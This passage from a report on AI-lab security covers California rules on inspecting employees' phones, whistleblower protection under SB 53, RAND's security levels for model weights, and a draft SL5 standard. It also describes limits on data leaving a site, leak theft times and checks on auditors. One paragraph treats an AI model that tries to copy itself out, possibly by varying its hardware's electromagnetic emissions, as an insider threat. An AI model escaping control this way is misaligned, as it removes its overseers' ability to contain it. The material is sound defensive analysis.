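A more specific rule, section 980 of the state's Labor Code, bars employers from asking staff to share the passwords to their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence or reveal its contents. It defines social media to include text messages, instant messages, email and photographs. A California company that made employees open their personal chats for a guard every evening would probably break this law.

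Under the law's exception for investigations, an employer may ask an employee to divulge personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an allegation of misconduct, provided it uses the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI's request to see chats with a suspected leaker looks like the kind of request the exception covers, but whether it qualified depends on what the company had reason to believe about each researcher, which it hasn't disclosed.

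Lawyers could also argue about how the employer made the request. The exception mentions divulging content, while the ban also covers opening an account in front of the employer. Asking for a copy of one chat would be easier to defend under that wording, and less intrusive, than asking someone to unlock a phone and let a security officer scroll through it.

### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

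California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to someone with authority over them. Many worries about AI don't involve breaking any law, so in June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees called for wider protection. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

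SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, gives limited protection to employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report inside the company.

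SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. It doesn't list outside auditors or journalists. Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive might therefore qualify, if he reasonably believed the danger was serious enough, but his messages to Greenblatt probably would not. A federal law on trade secrets similarly gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not to those who tell a safety researcher.

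If any of the three sued under SB 53, they would first have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. It would probably have to disclose in court the details it has kept private.

Phone inspections can also expose reports that the law does protect. Someone who has written to the attorney general or a lawyer may have that correspondence on her phone. An examiner looking for a leak to the press could see it by accident, and she could not tell whether he had passed it on. A company can reduce this risk by using an outside examiner who searches only for agreed names and dates and reports only the matches.

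### Deterring leaks and deterring candour

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on. Their evidence is secondhand, and both have an interest in how the public sees the firings. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. METR declined to comment to NPR.

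The mechanism they describe is plausible even so. People take fewer chances when the penalty is severe and they can't tell what is prohibited. Here the penalty was dismissal, and staff have heard no detailed account of the offence. They also have older cases to remember. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written the memo about Chinese spying, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the company fired another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaking at about the same time. These cases don't show that OpenAI punishes safety work, but they may still discourage staff from contacting an auditor.

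OpenAI also has a serious interest in finding leaks, since a single conversation can give away a model's design. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Leaks can also make AI less safe. If Pachocki is right to fear a race towards models that can't be monitored, telling competitors that such a design works could help start that race.

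A phone inspection serves that interest poorly because its burden falls unevenly. A careful leaker may have left nothing on the phone, while an employee whose job is to deal with auditors will have many outside contacts on hers, some of whom may also know journalists. If the company treats those contacts as grounds for suspicion, it will most likely suspect the people auditors most need to hear from. Staff who expect an inspection may also stop writing things down, leaving the company with fewer records.

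The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hadn't happened by the time the Journal published its account. The company had said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and had reported a pilot with METR and Redwood. Individual employees could still be afraid, because a contract with an auditor doesn't establish what they may say to that auditor.

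Clear written rules would help both sides. Korbak wants companies to spell out how staff may deal with auditors, and Anthropic has told its staff that they may share information with METR except in categories such as model architecture. A company can also require staff to use a channel that keeps records for all contact with auditors. An investigator could then read the company's copy of the conversation and would seldom need to ask for anyone's phone.

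OpenAI could show its evidence for the three dismissals to an independent reviewer without publishing it. The researchers addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, any of which could appoint the reviewer. A reviewer who read the surviving messages and the policies in force in August could judge whether the three had broken a rule they had a fair chance of knowing about.

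## Proposed security standards for AI research sites

The most detailed proposals for guarding AI research focus on protecting model weights. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed more than 30 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and sorted protective measures into five levels. It defines each level by the attackers a site should be able to stop, and each level includes all the requirements of those below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks and does not propose a way to certify companies against them.

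| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and doors | Devices and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary guards of a commercial data centre | Each employee uses only an assigned device |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres, a log of visitors, and cameras, guards and ID readers at offices | Weights stay on servers and never go on laptops; staff shred work print-outs |
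| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers; frequent sweeps for intruders | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices; USB ports that reject unapproved devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval | No phones, laptops or USB sticks inside or near the place that holds the weights |
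| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone | Frequent inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables; cameras, speakers and USB ports physically removed or disabled |

An ordinary secure office, with guards, cameras and badge readers, fits SL2. That level isn't meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Its experts estimated that a criminal syndicate trying to bribe or persuade an employee would succeed against an arbitrary target 60 to 80 per cent of the time, and a top state more than 80 per cent of the time. These rough figures are rounded averages of the experts' opinions. RAND also notes that recruiters can hide who they are, for example by claiming to represent a cause the employee supports or presenting the bribe as payment for trying out a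 new product.

From SL3 upwards, RAND adds background checks, repeated screening of people with access to the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of exfiltration, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. The training helps only if someone acts on the reports, as Jack Teixeira's case showed.

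### Fifty people and one door

At SL3, RAND gives companies three ways to let staff work with weights. Staff can use an interface that performs only approved operations, such as running the model on a piece of text. They can run any code they like on a machine that lets out very little data. Or they can work freely in a sealed room whose computers have no outside connection, while security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

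The sealed room's security depends on searching people as they leave, which is much more practical because RAND limits this kind of access to about 50 people. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the 3,000-person example, checking 50 people leaving once a day would raise about 250 false alarms a year, or one each working day, instead of 15,000. If one exit in the year were a theft, an alarm would have about a 1 in 310 chance of being real, instead of 1 in 18,750. Guards could spend ten minutes searching each person, which would take a little over eight hours a day.

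RAND assumes that people can't carry much information out of such a room on paper or in their heads, but warns that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying digital technology. Glasses and hearing aids that can store data are likely examples.

The levels also include tests. At SL3, testers try to break into the building, and at SL4 a team starts inside the secure area and looks for ways to get information out. If that team also tried to carry test drives past the guards, the company would learn how often it catches them.

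### How long a terabyte would take to leave

Both proposals would limit how fast data can leave the place that holds the weights, so that stealing them takes too long to be worthwhile. The limit has to be in the hardware, for example in low-capacity cables, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure, but they tell each company to base the limit on the size of its model and list the right threshold among their open questions.

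RAND gives several examples, with very different results for a 1-terabyte model. The last column assumes that a thief needs only a tenth of the data.

| RAND's example | Data allowed out in a year | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 per cent of the weights' size a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3: one server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
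| SL3: 50 researchers with 1 gigabyte a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5 per cent of the weights' size a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND advises companies to assume that the data a thief needs is at least ten times smaller than the model file. A thief could store each weight in 4 bits with little loss of quality, and a quarter of the weights of some models might be enough to be dangerous.

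The quotas for researchers are much looser than the 1 per cent limit RAND suggests for the same kind of access. If all 50 used their full quota, they would take out 60 per cent of a 1-terabyte model in a year. That would require a large conspiracy or an attacker in control of all 50 accounts, but a company that adopted RAND's limit would still have to cut the quota or the number of accounts.

For any model smaller than 12 terabytes, the SL5 ceiling allows more data to leave than the SL4 limit does. However, the SL4 limit applies to connections that run all the time, while at SL5 several people must review and approve each removal, up to a total of 50 gigabytes a month. RAND expects these removals to be rare.

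All these limits depend on model weights being much larger than anything else that needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company would need other controls if that stopped being true. At 50 gigabytes a month, someone could take out a dangerous 200-gigabyte model in four months.

### The SL5 Standard's sealed network

Thiergart and colleagues turned the top level into draft requirements for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach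 SL5 within six months of deciding to. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The SL5 network, on which a company develops, trains and runs its protected models, is air-gapped. Within it, separate Weight Enclaves hold the models' weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers do their other work elsewhere on the network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments.

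The rules cover offices as well as data centres. Staff can reach protected information only from a Red Zone built to standards based on ICD 705, even if they work in San Francisco and the servers are in another state. The rules would bar an engineer from opening a protected file at home, as Ko Yi-ping of TSMC did.

| | What the draft requires | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Badges | Several proofs of identity at interlocking doors; an escort for anyone without the top clearance | Whether to record exits and compare them with entries |
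| Personal devices | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones in a Red Zone | Storage that neither transmits nor records, and how guards enforce the ban |
| Storage media | Encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" for large transfers out of an enclave | What the safeguards are and who carries the media |
| Exits | Interlocking doors, as at entrances | Whether guards search people or bags |

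A memory card is neither a wireless device nor a camera, so the ban on devices doesn't clearly cover it. RAND's SL4 rule is broader and also bans USB sticks. It may well be that these gaps are meant to be filled. The draft adds to the NIST catalogue, which already includes exit checks but leaves their frequency to each organisation, and further requirements from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 are planned.

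A company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its Red Zones. In US intelligence agencies, the official who accredits a room can't also waive its defects. A chief security officer under pressure to open an office would face no such check. The proposal lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as another kind of insider. It contains no measures specific to that threat, but most of its defences against states would also help. For instance, according to the draft, an advanced model might send messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions from its hardware. The shielded racks required for an enclave would block those signals, as well as emissions that a spy might try to pick up with an antenna.

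### When the weights have to travel

Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. To move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows, a company has to carry it on encrypted physical media. Copying a finished model to a second data centre would therefore mean carrying a drive out of the facility.

An air gap would block the routes that Linwei Ding used at Google and that Hacktron AI's researchers used to reach OpenAI's shared code repository in July 2026, neither of which went through a door. But once the network is sealed, the door becomes the main way out for thieves as well as couriers. Manning carried discs out of a room whose network also had an air gap.

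Sites might approve large, frequent shipments of data. In one speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that separate sites could train a model together by exchanging updates once a day on physical media. If each update were as large as a 1-terabyte model, one site would send out 365 terabytes a year, about 600 times what RAND's SL5 ceiling allows. Guards who saw a courier with a drive every day would soon stop finding it unusual, so it would help if the company used drives that look unlike anything an employee might own.

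RAND is stricter about how weights may leave. At SL5, it would let them leave an isolated network only inside a sealed device that can run the model but can't release the weights. In 2024 it knew of no such device for AI. Other data would have to leave on encrypted media that are easy to destroy and hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model the limit would be 10 gigabytes, so a thief using only approved media would need at least 100 trips, giving random searches many chances to catch them.

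Encryption protects a lost or stolen drive, as long as whoever has it doesn't also get the key. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for operations on weights and suggest splitting knowledge of the keys so that no one person can unlock the data. But encryption also prevents a guard from checking whether a drive holds the approved files.

Someone therefore has to check the data before it goes onto the drive. Two people could confirm the contents, record the serial number and seal the drive, and the guard would only have to match the number and the seal to a written authorisation. Couriers of classified documents already work similarly from an inventory. The procedure would fail if both people were dishonest, or if one of them signed without looking.

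An air gap also makes it more important to check what people carry in. RAND cites a press report that the operation behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with malware on a USB device. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending all outside data to a physically separate staging area, where software would screen it and people would review anything flagged. They acknowledge that even the best available screening can't reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt an AI model.

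### Why a door protects insights less than weights

RAND limited its 2024 study to model weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster both need to know. Many insights also take up little data, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stressed in RAND's later study, so limits on data transfer do little to protect them.

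A limit of 50 gigabytes a month would stretch the theft of a terabyte over 20 months, but it is nearly 18 times the size of everything Ding took from Google. To stop a theft like his, the people who approve each removal would have to read the documents and recognise what was valuable in them.

Many more people also have access to insights than to weights. If 50 employees work directly with the weights and 3,000 know something worth stealing, checking all 3,000 would produce 60 times as many false alarms as checking the 50, and the checks would have to find notes as well as drives.

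The SL5 draft lets a company choose which intelligence-room rules to adopt, depending on whether it is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen algorithms. Thiergart and colleagues don't list the rules a company could drop. Soundproofing seems a likely candidate, because model weights are too large to steal by listening to a conversation. Without it, though, research discussions would be exposed to eavesdropping.

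RAND's levels have a similar gap. SL3 includes sweeps for unauthorised devices among its measures for protecting weights, so a company could meet the requirement without sweeping its meeting rooms. The sweeps could miss a place like OpenAI's executive conference room, where staff found a recorder in September 2026. SL4 bans phones near the company's network. This ban reaches further into the offices, but it allows exceptions for employees.

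### How far laboratories have got

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues still found large gaps in March 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection for data in use depends on the host computer's processor, and the chips' security design doesn't cover physical attacks. Someone with physical access to the machine may therefore be able to get round defences that would stop a remote hacker, so companies depend more on guards and doors when chip security is weaker.

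At least one laboratory, Anthropic, has adopted a limit on outgoing data as part of its protections for AI Safety Level 3, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. AI Safety Level 3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. A bandwidth limit is only one of the many measures that RAND lists.

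OpenAI's fingerprint readers and restrictions on internet access, reported in 2025, also resemble parts of the higher levels. But RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Even at SL1, it expects a company to limit codebase access to the groups of staff who need it. OpenAI's shared code repository may fall short of that, though the company says much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere. Outsiders can't assign a company a single level from evidence like this.

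Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse it. Their help suggests that both companies take the subject seriously, though it doesn't commit either company to the standard.

### What the rules would cost researchers

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people can use them, while others called that limit unnecessary or impractical.

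They also argued about limits on outgoing data. Supporters thought the limits would barely affect legitimate work, and critics thought they would do severe harm and still not work. A rough calculation suggests the effect on legitimate work depends on who is using the model. For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's SL4 limit allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four characters a token, the unit in which language models produce text, that is about 400 tokens or 300 words a second, faster than 70 people together could read. But eight AI agents outside the enclave, each needing 50 tokens a second from the model, would use up the whole allowance.

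Thiergart and colleagues reply that a company can process the model's output inside the enclave and send out only what people need. They suggest, for example, removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out. That would save a lot of bandwidth, but safety researchers who read the reasoning for signs of trouble, as Korbak and Balesni proposed, would have to work inside the enclave. If the company didn't plan for that, removing the reasoning would hinder safety research.

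Security reviews also slow people down. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before accepting any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that others have time to block it. Ten changes, each depending on the last, would take at least ten days. The delay is manageable if the code rarely changes. Thiergart and colleagues similarly limit delays by applying strict rules inside the enclave and allowing more freedom to experiment on the wider network.

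Remote work would be harder to preserve. Everyone who used the SL5 network would have to go to a Red Zone, including the many researchers who never touch the weights, and the two-person rule would stop anyone from working there alone at night or at the weekend. A company could build Red Zones in several cities to cut commuting, though this would be expensive. TSMC's engineers allowed photographs to be taken at home and in a meeting room, so requiring people to work in a Red Zone would address a real way for secrets to leak, but a company might reasonably apply the requirement only to its most sensitive projects.

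The rules could also make hiring harder. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires every employee to complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. People at the third level have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth have to give notice of travel, and those at the fifth also face restrictions after they leave the job. A laboratory that recruits around the world would probably lose some candidates. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens and how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

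They concede that private vetting can't match government vetting against a sophisticated adversary. This is one reason they want a second person involved in sensitive operations, and they suggest that companies may have to seek government help with vetting.

Their main answer to these costs is for companies to prepare now and apply the rules only when their models become dangerous enough to need them. RAND similarly suggests matching protection to a model's risk. This approach makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years to replace. Habits may be harder to change on schedule. A laboratory that waited until the last six months would have to move its researchers into sealed rooms, take away their phones and end home working just as its most important model was nearly ready.

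### Letting outside auditors in

An outside auditor needs to see some of the things these controls are meant to hide. At RAND's SL3, an outside team that tests a company's security gets the company's code, designs, employee credentials and any other access that would help it test another part of the system. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or to the protected area around them. A company would have to decide which rule applied to an evaluator such as METR.

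Thiergart and colleagues offer a possible compromise, since their rule on escorted, logged visits to a Red Zone could cover auditors as well as vendors. An auditor could read records there on a company machine and leave without copies. The log would show what the auditor had seen, and staff would have less reason to discuss secrets over Signal. The two-person rule would require a lot of staff time, since two cleared employees who stayed with an audit team for 20 eight-hour days would spend 320 hours on it between them.

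The auditor still has to take out at least a report. Twenty pages of text come to about 60 kilobytes, so a limit on data would not stop it, and someone has to check the report for secrets before it leaves. If the company does that alone, it could also remove findings that embarrass it. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on the categories that may be cut, such as model architecture, which Anthropic already tells its staff not to share with METR. They could also give the uncut report to someone both trust, who could settle disputes over deletions.

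Interviews are harder to arrange because staff may not speak freely about safety problems while a cleared colleague listens. The escort could watch through a glass partition inside the Red Zone without hearing the conversation, but the company would then have to trust the auditor with whatever the employee said.
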